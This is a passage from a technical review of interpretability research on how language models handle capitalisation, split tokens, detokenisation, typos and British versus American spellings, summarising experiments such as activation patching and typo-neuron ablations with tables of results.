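Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024) had earlier found the same gap with other kinds of emphasis. In *It Is Not About What You Say*, they marked parts of reading-comprehension prompts with asterisks, quotation marks or tags. Emphasis raised accuracy from 43.2% to 47.3% on average, but the gains had no clear relation to how much attention the marked text received. For example, GPT-2 Large improved from 22.1% to 29.7% when quotation marks around the question replaced asterisks, but its average attention to the question did not change.

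The gap also occurs without emphasis. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that the later layers of vision-language models attend more to the relevant part of an image than to the rest, even when the answer is wrong. *Magnifying What Matters* (2026) reports a similar result for models that read text from images. In audio models, *TRACE* (2026) found that the relevant sound was the main influence on between 67% and 73% of wrong answers. It measured each sound's influence on the answer instead of raw attention. A model can find the evidence and still use it incorrectly, so a shift in attention from a change of case doesn't predict whether accuracy will rise or fall.

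### Capitals as emphasis

Writers use capitals to stress a word, so a model trained to predict human text has reason to learn what they signal. The experiments with merged vocabularies showed that discarding case makes the following words harder to predict. Dillitzer and colleagues looked for this sense of emphasis by asking Qwen2.5-7B which single word in a sentence had received its "primary focus". They used 500 sentences with neutral content and one chosen word in each:

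| Case of the chosen word | Rest of the sentence | How often the model named it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 12.6% |
| Upper | Upper | 10.8% |
| Upper | Lower | 93.0% |
| Upper | Alternating | 35.0% |
| Title | Original | 59.6% |
| Alternating | Original | 81.8% |

Capitals had almost no effect when every word had them, so the model responds to emphasis relative to the surrounding text. Even one capital letter made a large difference. These results do not show that the model can observe its own attention, because anyone asked to name the focus of a sentence would probably choose the one word in capitals.

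A model's answers about emphasis can also differ from what it represents. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) studied which words carry stress in speech. A classifier detected 59.2% of the most strongly stressed words, and a prompted model detected 48.3%.

Advice from AI companies suggests that capitals affect larger models too. OpenAI tells developers that capitals are generally unnecessary with GPT-4.1 and can make it follow an instruction too strictly. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...", because Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may otherwise use the tool too often. That change also removes the words "critical" and "must", so the capitals may be only part of the cause.

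### The word survives the change of case

A model can treat capitals as emphasis and still recognise the capitalised word. The study's best evidence of this recognition comes from prompts written entirely in one case, where case can't single out the answer. Putting the prompt in all capitals changed MMLU-Pro accuracy by at most 1.5 points in any of the seven models that answer directly, and all lower case changed it by less than half a point. The weakest models scored too low for their accuracy to fall much, but Qwen2.5-14B scored 52.7% in ordinary case and 51.7% in capitals. Much of the knowledge these questions require would have appeared in training mainly in ordinary case, so to use it the model has to connect "PHOTOSYNTHESIS" with "photosynthesis".

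Lower case seems equally harmless in practical use. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested whether models could identify what a user wants from a short request. Among the 28 models with reasonable accuracy, converting the requests to lower case caused no measurable loss, whereas typing errors lowered accuracy more than any other change.

Converting text to upper case is somewhat riskier. On ARC, it lowered Gemma-3-1B's score by six points and Mistral-7B's by more than three. Some of this loss probably comes from the tokeniser. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) compared an ordinary model with one that builds each word's vector from its individual bytes, so that capitals do not change the number of word-level units. When the prompts were in capitals, the ordinary model's accuracy fell three times as far. Both models received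 unfamiliar capitals, but only the ordinary one also had to combine unfamiliar tokens into words.

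## Interventions that show how pieces are joined into words

When capitals split a word into several tokens, the model has to recombine them. This process, called detokenisation, has two main steps. First, attention heads copy information about the earlier tokens to the position of the last one. MLPs then turn the combined information into a vector close to the one the model would produce if the whole word were a single token.

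Much of the evidence comes from experiments that intervene inside the model. Nearly all of them keep a word's characters fixed and change only how the word is split into tokens. They can explain how "Jo" and "hn" become "John", but they don't directly test what happens to "JO" and "HN".

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, trace the term "detokenization" to Elhage and others, who in 2022 examined single neurons in models they had trained. Some neurons in the early layers responded to words split into several tokens, such as "Libertarian" ("Libert" and "arian"). Neurons near the output seemed to do the reverse. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, give the example of a neuron that responds to " st" and promotes "rag", which helps the model write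 "straggler". These individual cases did not establish how general the process was or whether the model depended on it.

### An inner lexicon

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Tokens to Words* that a model has an "inner lexicon" of words it can recognise from their pieces, and that this lexicon is larger than the tokeniser's vocabulary. To test first whether Llama-2-7B distinguishes words from nonwords, they took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces, keeping each in a typical position so that endings such as "ing" still came at the end. A classifier then labelled each hidden state as a word or nonword according to the four most similar examples it had seen. At the last piece, its accuracy was close to chance in the first layers and reached 89% at layer 13. At the second-to-last piece it reached only 61%, although those pieces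 also had familiar neighbours. The model therefore seems to detect that a word is complete, and not just that its pieces often occur together.

Recognising that something is a word is easier than identifying which word it is. To test identification, Kaplan and colleagues split single-token words at random into two to five pieces, such as "ca" and "ts" for "cats". At each layer, they compared the hidden state at the last piece with every input embedding in the vocabulary. By layer 15, the original word's embedding was the closest in more than 80% of cases, and for 93.2% of the words it was the closest in at least one layer.

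A word that never had its own token has no embedding to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues inserted the hidden state of its last piece into a separate prompt that asked the model to repeat a word, at the position where the word would go. Llama-2-7B wrote out the full word in 64% of cases when the vector came from layers 5 to 7. For 77.4% of the words, it succeeded with a vector from at least one layer. The researchers suggest that the other 22.6% may be missing from the inner lexicon. Another possibility is that the hidden state represents those words in a form that the model can't use as input.

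Kaplan and colleagues also measured when the model combines the pieces. In layers 1 and 2 (counting from zero), the second piece of a two-token word attended to the first piece more than an ordinary single-token word attended to the token before it. In most later layers it attended less, presumably because the last position already held the relevant information from the first.

To find out whether the MLPs matter, the researchers split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and looked for MLP outputs that already resembled the embedding of the whole word. These occurred in about 5% of layers. When the researchers set these outputs to zero, the hidden state matched the word 18% of the time, down from 85%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little effect. The test is partly circular, because they chose outputs that pointed towards a word's embedding and then measured closeness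 to that embedding.

A second test avoids the problem by measuring how well the model can use the word. The model had to name the capital of a country whose name was split into two pieces. It was right 88% of the time, compared with 95% for intact names. Removing random MLP outputs lowered the score to 74%, while removing the MLP outputs that resembled the country's name lowered it to 41%, so the model relies on those outputs to answer.

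Kaplan and colleagues also tested the combined vectors as new vocabulary entries. For each word that the model could repeat from a hidden state, they took the earliest such state and mapped it to an input embedding and an output embedding. They trained a correction to these new vectors without changing the model's own weights. The model could then read and write the word as one token.

| Text | Words tried | Words added | Reduction in tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy with averaged pieces |
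|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 14,100 | 10,100 | 10.5% | 52.2% | 51.9% | 47.3% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 9,500 | 5,400 | 13.5% | 51.7% | 51.1% | 47.9% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 4,400 | 700 | 14.5% | 53.5% | 53.2% | 21.1% |

Accuracy is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly. The last column gives the result when each new word gets the average of its pieces' vectors. The model had never received such a hidden state as an input during training, yet its accuracy fell by less than one point, which is strong evidence that the vector can stand in for the word. The replacement worked less well on the added words in English Wikipedia, where accuracy fell from 32.2% to 28.4%, even when the researchers also counted the word's original first piece as correct. Few Arabic words passed the initial check, which suggests that the inner lexicon is much less complete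 outside English.

### Which component does what

Kaplan and colleagues located detokenisation in a range of layers. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to trace it to particular components. They took 8,933 English words that are single tokens in Llama-2-7B and gave the model each word both whole and artificially split.

They measure success by canonicity, the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the last piece of the split word and the hidden state of the whole word, both at layer 30 of 32. Canonicity predicts behaviour fairly well. The model's most likely next token was the same as for the whole word 78% of the time among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, compared with 24% among the lowest fifth.

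A word can succeed with one split and fail with another. After "ad" + "vanced", the model predicts continuations such as "technology", much as it does after the intact word. After "advance" + "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it has taken the "d" as the beginning of "draft" or "diet". Other words follow the same pattern:

| Input | Canonicity | Difference from the whole word's predictions | Most likely next tokens |
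|---|---|---|---|
| "shown" | – | – | "in", "on", "below" |
| "sh" + "own" | 0.96 | 0.06 | "in", "on", "below" |
| "show" + "n" | 0.29 | 4.51 | "ights", "roll", "eth" |
| "median" | – | – | "household", "income", "sal" |
| "med" + "ian" | 0.92 | 0.31 | "et", "income", "of" |
| "media" + "n" | 0.26 | 5.85 | "ation", "in", "ama" |

The third column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. Busigin and Pinter picked these words from those with the largest gap between their best and worst splits, so most words differ less. The failures are still surprising because a person would find "advance" + "d" and "show" + "n" the more natural divisions. A likely explanation is that "vanced" is almost certainly the end of "advanced", whereas "d" or "n" could begin or end thousands of words.

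To separate the work of attention from that of the MLPs, Busigin and Pinter built pairs of splits that share one piece. In each pair, one word has high canonicity and the other has low canonicity. "Po" + "or" successfully becomes "poor" (0.91), but "err" + "or" largely fails to become "error" (0.48). Since the last piece is the same, any difference at that position has to come from the first piece, and only attention can bring it there. The experiment has three steps:

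1. Run "po" + "or" and save what layer 1's attention adds at "or".
2. Run "err" + "or" and replace what layer 1's attention adds at "or" with the saved vector.
3. Let the rest of the second run continue as usual, and compare its hidden state at layer 30 with that of the whole word "poor".

If s is the similarity to "poor", the share of the gap that the replacement closes is

(s_patched − s_failed) / (s_successful − s_failed).

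On average over such pairs, s was 0.44 in the failed run, 0.69 after patching and 0.91 in the successful run. Replacing a single vector therefore closed (0.69 − 0.44) / (0.91 − 0.44) = 53% of the gap between a failed run, such as the one on "error", and a successful run, such as the one on "poor". No other single component had as large an effect in this setting. Replacing the output of the most influential MLP, at layer 2, closed 28% of the gap.

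Other pairs share the first piece, such as "fo" + "lder", which succeeds, and "fo" + "od", which fails. In these pairs, attention copies nearly the same information in both runs. Replacing its output at layer 1 closed only 1% of the gap, while replacing the layer 1 MLP's output closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention delivers a signal about the first piece and the MLP combines it with the last piece.

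The evidence for the MLP's role is a little weaker than that for attention's. The last piece differs in these pairs, so an MLP that only passed on a processed version of "lder" would also move the result towards "folder". A vector from an unrelated word closed only 12% of the gap, which rules out a general boost from any successful word. A better control would take the MLP's output from another word ending in "lder".

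Both replacements also changed the model's predictions. After the attention patch, the most likely next token matched the one predicted after the intact source word in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%. Among the successful splits, agreement reached 60.4%. The MLP patch raised agreement from 1.9% to 26.8%. Patching from unrelated words left agreement below 4% in both tests.

The attention effect is much stronger between the pieces of a split word than between separate adjacent words. Busigin and Pinter repeated the patch on pairs of ordinary two-word sequences, such as "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure that works for both kinds of input, the patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for separate words.

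Three of the layer's attention heads carry most of the signal. Replacing the output of one closed 17% of the gap, and replacing the outputs of the other two closed 7%. Replacing all three at once closed 39%, much more than the sum of the separate effects, so these heads depend on one another.

The effect comes almost entirely from the heads' values, the information they copy from the first piece. Replacing their queries, keys or attention patterns had almost no effect. The heads still have to attend to the first piece, but they evidently do so well enough in both the successful and the failed run. The runs differ in the information copied from that piece, so comparing the attention patterns for "poor" and "error" would not reveal the cause of the failure.

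The vectors these heads write have an average cosine of only 0.053 with the embedding of the whole word, compared with −0.01 for the other heads, so the heads are not copying a finished word. Busigin and Pinter describe this as a nudge towards the word. The size of the nudge correlates moderately with whether the split eventually succeeds.

### Longer words and other models

Words split into more pieces take more layers to assemble, though not proportionally. Busigin and Pinter replaced the last piece's entire hidden state, one layer at a time, and recorded the layer at which this closed 80% of the gap. In Llama-2-7B, that happened by layer 2 for words of two pieces, layer 5 for words of three or four, and layer 6 for words of six.

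The last piece of a word gets some of its information about the beginning of the word indirectly, through the middle pieces. The researchers compared words that differ only in their first piece, such as "ant" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion" and "part" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion", and inserted the middle pieces' hidden states from the failed word into the successful one. Because the middle tokens are identical, these hidden states can differ only in the information they carry from the first piece. The replacement lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words.

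Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, observed partial words forming as a model joins tokens. Their model received the name "Layla" as "L" + "ay" + "la". They could read "Lay" from the hidden state at "ay" in the first layer, and the full name at "la" in the fifth. They found similar partial words in several languages, including Gujarati, and used them to extend Kaplan and colleagues' method of adding vocabulary entries.

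Busigin and Pinter found the two steps in all twelve models they tested, from eight families. The speed depended on how a model represents token order. Six models, including Llama 2, use rotary encoding, which builds the distance between two tokens into their attention score. These models closed 80% of the gap for two-piece words by layers 1 to 3. Five older models, including two versions of GPT-2, learn a separate vector for each numbered position and add it to the token's embedding. They reached 80% at layers 5 to 10. The twelfth model, BLOOM, uses a third method and reached 80% at layer 5.

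GPT-J and GPT-Neo share a tokeniser and a training corpus, but GPT-J, which uses rotary encoding, reached the threshold at layer 1, while GPT-Neo, which uses learned positions, reached it at layer 5. GPT-J is also several times larger, but size does not separate the two groups overall. Busigin and Pinter suggest, but did not test, that a rotary model can find the previous token in one step, whereas the others must first compute its position.

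Because the process finishes early, its outcome can be detected early. The researchers averaged the layer 2 hidden states of successful splits and of failed ones in Llama-2-7B, and used the direction between the two averages to classify other words. Given one success and one failure, this classifier ranked the success higher 94% of the time. In principle, a developer could use this signal to detect a badly assembled word before the model answers.

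### Retrieval or composition?

According to Kaplan and colleagues, attention gathers the pieces and the MLPs retrieve the stored word that matches them. Busigin and Pinter argue that the MLP instead composes the word continuously. They multiplied the layer 1 MLP's output by a factor α between 0 and 4. Average canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at α = 1, then declined. They take the lack of a sudden step as evidence against a discrete lookup.

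This experiment can't settle the matter, because the researchers scaled the vector after the MLP had produced it. Suppose the hidden state is (1, 0), the vector for the whole word is (1, 1), and the MLP retrieves the missing part, (0, 1), in a single all-or-nothing lookup. Multiplying the retrieved part by α gives (1, α), and its cosine with the whole word is

(1 + α) / √(2(1 + α²)).

This is 0.71 at α = 0, 1 at α = 1 and 0.95 at α = 2, so a discrete lookup would also produce a smooth rise and fall. Scaling the signal that enters the MLP would be a better test because a lookup should then switch on at some threshold.

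The two accounts are also closer than the contrast suggests. Kaplan and colleagues describe a "soft" lexicon that combines several vectors to represent a word and may store the same word in more than one layer. Their results also count against a table with one entry for every sequence of pieces. A tokeniser that has a token for "cats" would hardly ever produce "ca" + "ts", so the model had little chance to memorise such splits, yet it identified the word in some layer for 93.2% of them.

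The extent to which models combine pieces by simple addition may differ between model families. In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) ran the two halves of a word through a model separately and added the resulting vectors. They then applied the same rotation for all words and checked whether the nearest whole-word vector was the right one. This worked well at nearly all depths in Aya Expanse and Gemma 2, but only in the earlier layers of Falcon and Qwen2.5, and hardly at all in Llama 3 beyond the embeddings.

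When Peng and colleagues ran both halves together, so that attention could connect them, addition also worked well in Llama 3's middle layers. This fits Busigin and Pinter's results for Llama 2, where attention was also important. Addition was more accurate for words with meaningful parts, like "prepared", than for roots like "progress", whose meaning does not come from smaller units. A model may therefore need to rely more on something like memory for roots and names than for words with regular endings.

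If a model needed a separate stored association for each sequence of pieces, it would have to learn "JO" + "HN" separately from "Jo" + "hn". A more general way of combining pieces could work for forms that were rare in training.

### Words entered letter by letter

Splitting every word into single characters is the most extreme way to retokenise a text. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions in this form and looked for the original tokens in the models' hidden states.

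At each character's position, they listed the five vocabulary entries whose input embeddings best matched the hidden state. Let T be the set of distinct tokens in the ordinary version of the question, and P the set of all entries listed at a given layer. The recovery score for that layer is

R = |T ∩ P| / |T|.

If a question has 20 distinct ordinary tokens and 15 of them appear in these lists, it scores 75%. The measure is lenient because a 100-character question allows up to 500 guesses, and a match counts anywhere in the text. When Yang and colleagues counted only matches within the word's own characters, the scores dropped slightly but the differences between models and layers remained.

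They then tested whether the models use the recovered words. They removed the hidden state's component along a word's output embedding at the positions of that word's characters, from a chosen layer through the last. Accuracy fell sharply when the removal began in the early layers and hardly at all when it began late. This suggests that the models use the words in the early layers and no longer use them in the later ones. But starting earlier also means removing the component at more layers, so some of the larger drop in accuracy may come from the size of the intervention. Removing the directions of unrelated words over the same layers would show how much.

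In another intervention, aimed at how words form, Yang and colleagues blocked attention between the characters of each original token but left all other attention intact. Doing this in the first five layers lowered the recovery scores of all three models they tested. Accuracy also fell when the blocking began in early layers, but much less when it began later.

In one example, the model received "What is the capital of France?" letter by letter and gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9998. When the researchers blocked attention only among the letters of "France", that probability dropped to 0.18, while "Rome" got 0.17 and "Berlin" 0.12. The model still predicted capital cities but had lost most of the information about which country the question named.

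The recovery scores do not line up neatly with accuracy. The table gives results for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions:

| Model | Accuracy with ordinary tokens | Change with single characters | Highest recovery score in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 69.9% |

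Llama recovers more of the words than Qwen but loses over fifteen times as many points. Timing is part of the explanation, as most of Llama's recovery may come too late to help with the answer. The table reports each model's best layer, which for Llama is late. In its early layers, Llama recovers only about a quarter of the words. Removing those words does great damage, while removing the many that appear later does little.

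Within a model family, stronger early recovery goes with smaller losses, and both improve with size. In Qwen2.5, the loss on ARC-Easy shrinks from 24.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 6.7 at 3 billion and 2.3 at 7 billion. Size can't explain the gap between families, because the 3-billion Qwen loses far less than the Llama model of about the same size. The timing of recovery doesn't fully explain it either, because Mistral-7B has a recovery curve broadly like that of Qwen2.5-7B but loses 58.4 points.

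Part of the problem may be that the measure detects a word only if the hidden state resembles that word's input embedding, while a model could represent the word in other directions. Qwen's score is especially low for tokens of five or more characters, at 39%, compared with 72% for Llama. Qwen answers the questions well, so it probably represents more of these words than the measure detects. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge a similar limit to canonicity, which counts a split as a partial failure if the model represents the word differently but can still use it.

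### When capitals change the pieces

Kamoda and colleagues provide some direct evidence about case. They calculated attention scores from the weights of GPT-2 small's first layer without running the model. The input at each position is the sum of a token embedding e and a position embedding p, so a head's score for reading from position j while at position i includes the product

(eᵢ + pᵢ) W (eⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ.

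Multiplying out the attention score separates the effect of the tokens' identities, eᵢWeⱼᵀ, from the effect of their positions. The position terms increase attention to nearby tokens, and the token term shows which earlier tokens a head attends to more strongly because of their identity. In one of the twelve heads, the token pairs with high token terms matched the pairs that often occur together in web text, with a score of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance.

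Several heads rank more than one written form of a word's first piece highly. From "iens", one head ranks " sap" above the 50,256 other tokens and " Sap" third, so it can help to assemble both "sapiens" and "Sapiens". From "yo", another head ranks "Tok" first and " Tok" second. These are selected examples, and they show where a head would read, not what it would copy. The second piece also stays the same in each example. Kamoda and colleagues did not examine cases where it changes too, as it would if "sapiens" were written in full capitals.

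Variants that differ only by a leading space are the most similar to the artificial splits in the other experiments, because the word keeps all its letters. Land and Meister found 5,178 words that are whole with a leading space and split without it, or the reverse. In 89% of them the split form has two pieces, the case that Busigin and Pinter studied most closely. The two-step account should apply to these words fairly directly, although Busigin and Pinter measured artificial splits and these splits occur in ordinary text.

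Changing a word's case can split it into many more tokens. Dillitzer and colleagues report that Llama 3's tokeniser cuts "unbelievably" into two tokens and "UNBELIEVABLY" into six. In Llama 2, according to the study of token erasure, "Hawaii" is two tokens ("Hawai" and "i") and "hawaii" is four ("ha", "w", "ai" and "i"). If Busigin and Pinter's timings apply to these words, Llama 2 would assemble most of "Hawaii" by layer 2 but would need until layer 5 for "hawaii". The two forms could then have quite different hidden states in the early layers and similar ones later, so comparing them at a single layer might be misleading.

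None of this shows that the assembled vectors are alike. To connect "JO" + "HN" with "John", a model must combine the pieces and treat the capitalised result as the same name. It might do both at once, or build a vector for "JOHN" first and then relate it to "John", and the interventions on split words cannot distinguish these possibilities. Busigin and Pinter converted all words to lower case before choosing the single-token ones. Yang and colleagues looked only for the exact original token, so a hidden state that matched "france" instead of "France" would have counted as a miss.

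Artificial splits may also make joining pieces into words look harder than it usually is. The sequence "ca" + "ts" is rare in training data, but if a tokeniser always cuts "JOHN" in two, those two pieces appear together whenever someone writes the name in capitals. That repetition should help with common names and help less with rare ones. The failures that Kaplan and colleagues found among words that naturally have several tokens show that the joining process is far from complete.

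It is also unclear how a model keeps track of capitals after combining the pieces. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues trained probes to identify the current and preceding tokens from Llama 2's hidden states. The probes' accuracy fell steeply in the early layers at the last piece of a word, but not at the earlier pieces of names such as "Star Wars", so those earlier positions might preserve the original spelling even if the last one does not. Peng and colleagues found that information about a word's length persists through the layers of Aya Expanse and Gemma 2 but fades quickly in Llama 3. Neither study tested for case.

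A small change to Busigin and Pinter's method would address the main gap. GPT-2 has single tokens for both "JOHN" and "John", so researchers could artificially split "JOHN" into pieces and compare the last piece's vector with those of both whole forms at every layer, using "MARY" and "Mary" as baselines. If similarity to "JOHN" rose before similarity to "John", the model would be joining the pieces before connecting the two cases. Patching the assembled vector into a sentence about "John" would then show whether later layers can use it as the same name.

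## Misspellings and regional spellings

When "young" is split into "y" + "oung", the pieces still spell the word, so joining them correctly is enough to recover it. The misspelling "youneg", which may be split into "you" + "neg", is harder because joining the pieces gives a string that isn't a word, and the model must also infer which word the writer meant.

The letters alone sometimes don't show which word a writer meant. Someone who types "hose" may have meant "horse", "house", "nose" or "hose" itself. In "she rode the hose across the field", only the surrounding words point to "horse". Long words are less ambiguous, since hardly any English word except "relationship" looks like "relatinioshp". How much a model needs context therefore depends on the word and the error.

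### Recovering a word from its letters

In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested how well three Llama models recover scrambled words, such as "relatinioshp", with and without context. They chose words of at least ten letters that are single tokens when spelt correctly. They kept the first and last letters in place, scrambled between a quarter and all of the letters in between, and replaced some or all of the surrounding words with underscores. They compared the hidden state at the last token of the scrambled word with that of the original word.

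The cosine similarity was close to 1 by the final layer when a quarter of the inner letters were out of order, but it reached only about 0.5 when all of them were. Removing the context barely changed these results, so Wei and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on the word's form.

Their choice of words favours that conclusion, because a long word with its ends intact has few plausible alternatives. They also measured similarity at the scrambled word, where a left-to-right model has no access to later text. In "the hose that she rode", "rode" cannot change the vector at "hose". It could affect only later positions, which they did not measure.

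Garg and Beck (2026) also looked at those later positions in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*. They tested five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on questions they had damaged by deleting words, replacing them, scrambling their letters, or inserting irrelevant sentences. Scrambling letters did less harm than deleting or replacing words. For the replaced and scrambled words, they also used activation patching to put vectors from the undamaged question into the damaged run. In early layers, patching changed the correct answer's score most at the damaged positions. In later layers, the effect moved to other positions and finally to the last one, where the model produces its answer. By then, information from the damaged words has spread through the text, carrying the damage along with some information that may help to repair the meaning.

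The models also retain evidence that the text was damaged. From the earliest layers, a probe could tell damaged prompts from clean ones with an AUC of 0.96 to 1.00. (An AUC of 0.96 means that, given one prompt of each kind, the probe ranks them correctly 96% of the time.) Heavily damaged text is easy to detect, but the result still shows that a model can recover the meaning without losing the evidence of an error.

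### Neurons and heads that respond to typos

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, looked for the components that deal with misspellings. They gave ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families dictionary definitions and asked for the word defined, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". They kept only the definitions each model answered correctly, so accuracy without typos was 100%. They then added typos by inserting a random letter or digit into the most important words of the definition. Two such typos could turn "a young swan" into "a youneg s5wan".

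A typo usually also increases the number of tokens. To separate the two effects, the researchers made a third version of each definition with correct spelling but as many tokens as the misspelt one:

| Version | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Clean | "a", "young", "swan" |
| Typo | "a", "you", "neg", "swan" |
| Split | "a", "y", "oung", "swan" |

A neuron, in this study, is one of the values that an MLP computes on the way to its output. The researchers averaged each neuron's activity at the altered words and at the answer, and scored it as

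Δ = s(typo) − max(s(clean), s(split)).

Suppose a neuron has an average activity of 0.2 on clean text, 0.9 on split text and 1.0 on typos. Its score is 0.1, because it responds mainly to the extra tokens. The 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores are the "typo neurons".

All the models had many typo neurons in their middle layers. Gemma 2 also had many in its early layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 had more in their late layers. Tsuji and colleagues think that the early and late neurons use nearby tokens to correct a word and that the middle ones use the wider context. They infer this from earlier accounts of what each part of a model does, and did not measure which context the neurons use. When Gemma 2 answered correctly despite a typo, more typo neurons were active between about 20% and 40% of the way through the network. The middle layers are therefore a likely place for successful correction,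 though this evidence is only correlational.

The researchers tested whether the neurons matter by setting their outputs to zero and comparing the effect with that of removing the same number of random neurons. Each misspelt definition had one typo.

| Model | Neurons removed | Accuracy on clean text | Accuracy with a typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| | Random | 0.98 | 0.87 |
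| | Typo neurons | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 27B | None | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| | Random | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| | Typo neurons | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | None | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| | Random | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| | Typo neurons | 0.84 | 0.71 |

Removing the typo neurons from Gemma 2 2B lowered accuracy by 13 points on misspelt definitions and 16 points on clean ones, so these neurons are not specific to typos. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that they also process general features of grammar and word structure. Perhaps they help to identify words in any text and become more active when a word is hard to identify. In Qwen2.5 3B, accuracy fell more with typos (21 points) than without (16 points), so some models may have slightly more specialised neurons.

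A high score also doesn't show that a neuron helps the model handle the typo. The neuron could be active because the typo has disrupted its normal function, and the researchers acknowledge that their method can't distinguish the two. The 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 had more typo neurons in their early layers when they got the answer wrong.

The researchers looked for "typo heads" in a similar way, by measuring how far each head's attention was from an even spread over the text. The heads that changed most when a typo appeared spread their attention more widely. Tsuji and colleagues take this as evidence that the heads gather context to correct the typo. In an example where the definition "not refined or processed" was misspelled as "not refined or pbrocessed", they describe a head that appeared to use words with related meanings. But a head might also spread its attention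 because it can no longer find the token it usually matches.

Removing the typo heads gave mixed results. In Gemma 2 2B, it lowered accuracy on inputs with a typo to 0.75, compared with 0.80 when random heads were removed. In Gemma 2 27B, accuracy was 0.67 without the typo heads and only 0.33 without the random ones. The random selection may have included a few heads that matter for almost every task, and the researchers ran each test only once. The evidence that any heads specialise in typos is therefore weak.

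### Two correct spellings

"Colour" and "color" are both correct and occur often in training data, so we might expect their vectors to be closer than those of a word and its misspelling. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) tested this in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* They put British and American spellings into otherwise identical sentences, such as "The word is colour", and averaged the hidden states over each sentence. For comparison, they used sentences with altered characters and unrelated sentences. The table gives average cosine similarities for ten models with one to eight billion parameters.

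| Comparison | Embeddings | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| British and American spelling | 0.902 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Correct spelling and altered characters | 0.824 | 0.999 | 0.928 |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.504 | 0.997 | 0.814 |

The middle layer is uninformative because even unrelated sentences score 0.997, much as the shared fourth coordinate made all names look alike in the earlier toy model. The final layer separates the cases better. In that layer, regional spellings are 94% of the way from the unrelated baseline to a perfect match, since (0.989 − 0.814) / (1 − 0.814) = 0.94, but altered characters are only 61% of the way. Familiarity with both spellings probably helps, because "colour", unlike a random misspelling, is a common word.

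These figures overstate how similar the two words' own vectors are, because the sentences share all their other words. Many of the sentences also mention a word without using its meaning. The comparison is evidence that regional spellings get similar treatment, but it can't show how much of a word's own vector depends on the spelling.

A model's predictions show more clearly that it preserves the difference in spelling. Nielsen, Kirov and Roark (2023), in *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models*, tested whether a British spelling in a text makes a model more likely to predict another one. They gave T5, an older Google model that fills in gaps in a text, sentences like "My preferred words are flavour, ___, and tree". They then compared the probabilities of the British and American forms of a word, such as "harbour" and "harbor", scaled so that the two added up to 1. They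 also measured how often the two conventions occurred together in C4, the web text used to train T5.

| Test | British second word after an American one | British second word after a British one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, adjacent words | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| T5, ten words in between | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Training text, adjacent words | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Training text, words further apart | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
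| T5, invented second word | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

The spelling of the first word had a large effect on T5. The probability of a British spelling for the second word differed by 0.47 between "flavour" and "flavor", so the model did not treat them identically. The effect weakened when the two words were farther apart, although writers in the training text still spelled quite consistently at that distance. GPT-2 showed a similar pattern.

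Invented words such as "larbour" and "larbor" test whether T5 learned a general rule about endings like "-our". The difference of 0.12 suggests that it learned the rule only weakly and relied mostly on associations between particular words. British spelling therefore seems less like a general property than capitalisation, for which a single vector worked on thousands of words in Llama-3-8B.

T5 was also biased towards American spelling overall. After a British word it still gave the American form a probability of 0.39, while after an American word it gave the British form only 0.14. Nayeem and Rafiei found the same bias in newer models. All ten models they tested gave the British version of a sentence a lower probability, even when both versions had the same number of tokens. The smallest gap was 0.189 per token in natural log probability, which makes the British version of a five-token sentence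 about 2.6 times less probable.

Some gap is appropriate, because American spellings made up between 73% and 87% of the occurrences in the six public training collections that Nayeem and Rafiei examined. Without any clue to where the writer comes from, a model should assign a higher probability to the American form. However, the gap was larger in all five models that were further trained to act as assistants than in the versions without that training. They did not isolate the cause, but the 21 public datasets they examined for such training also favoured American forms.

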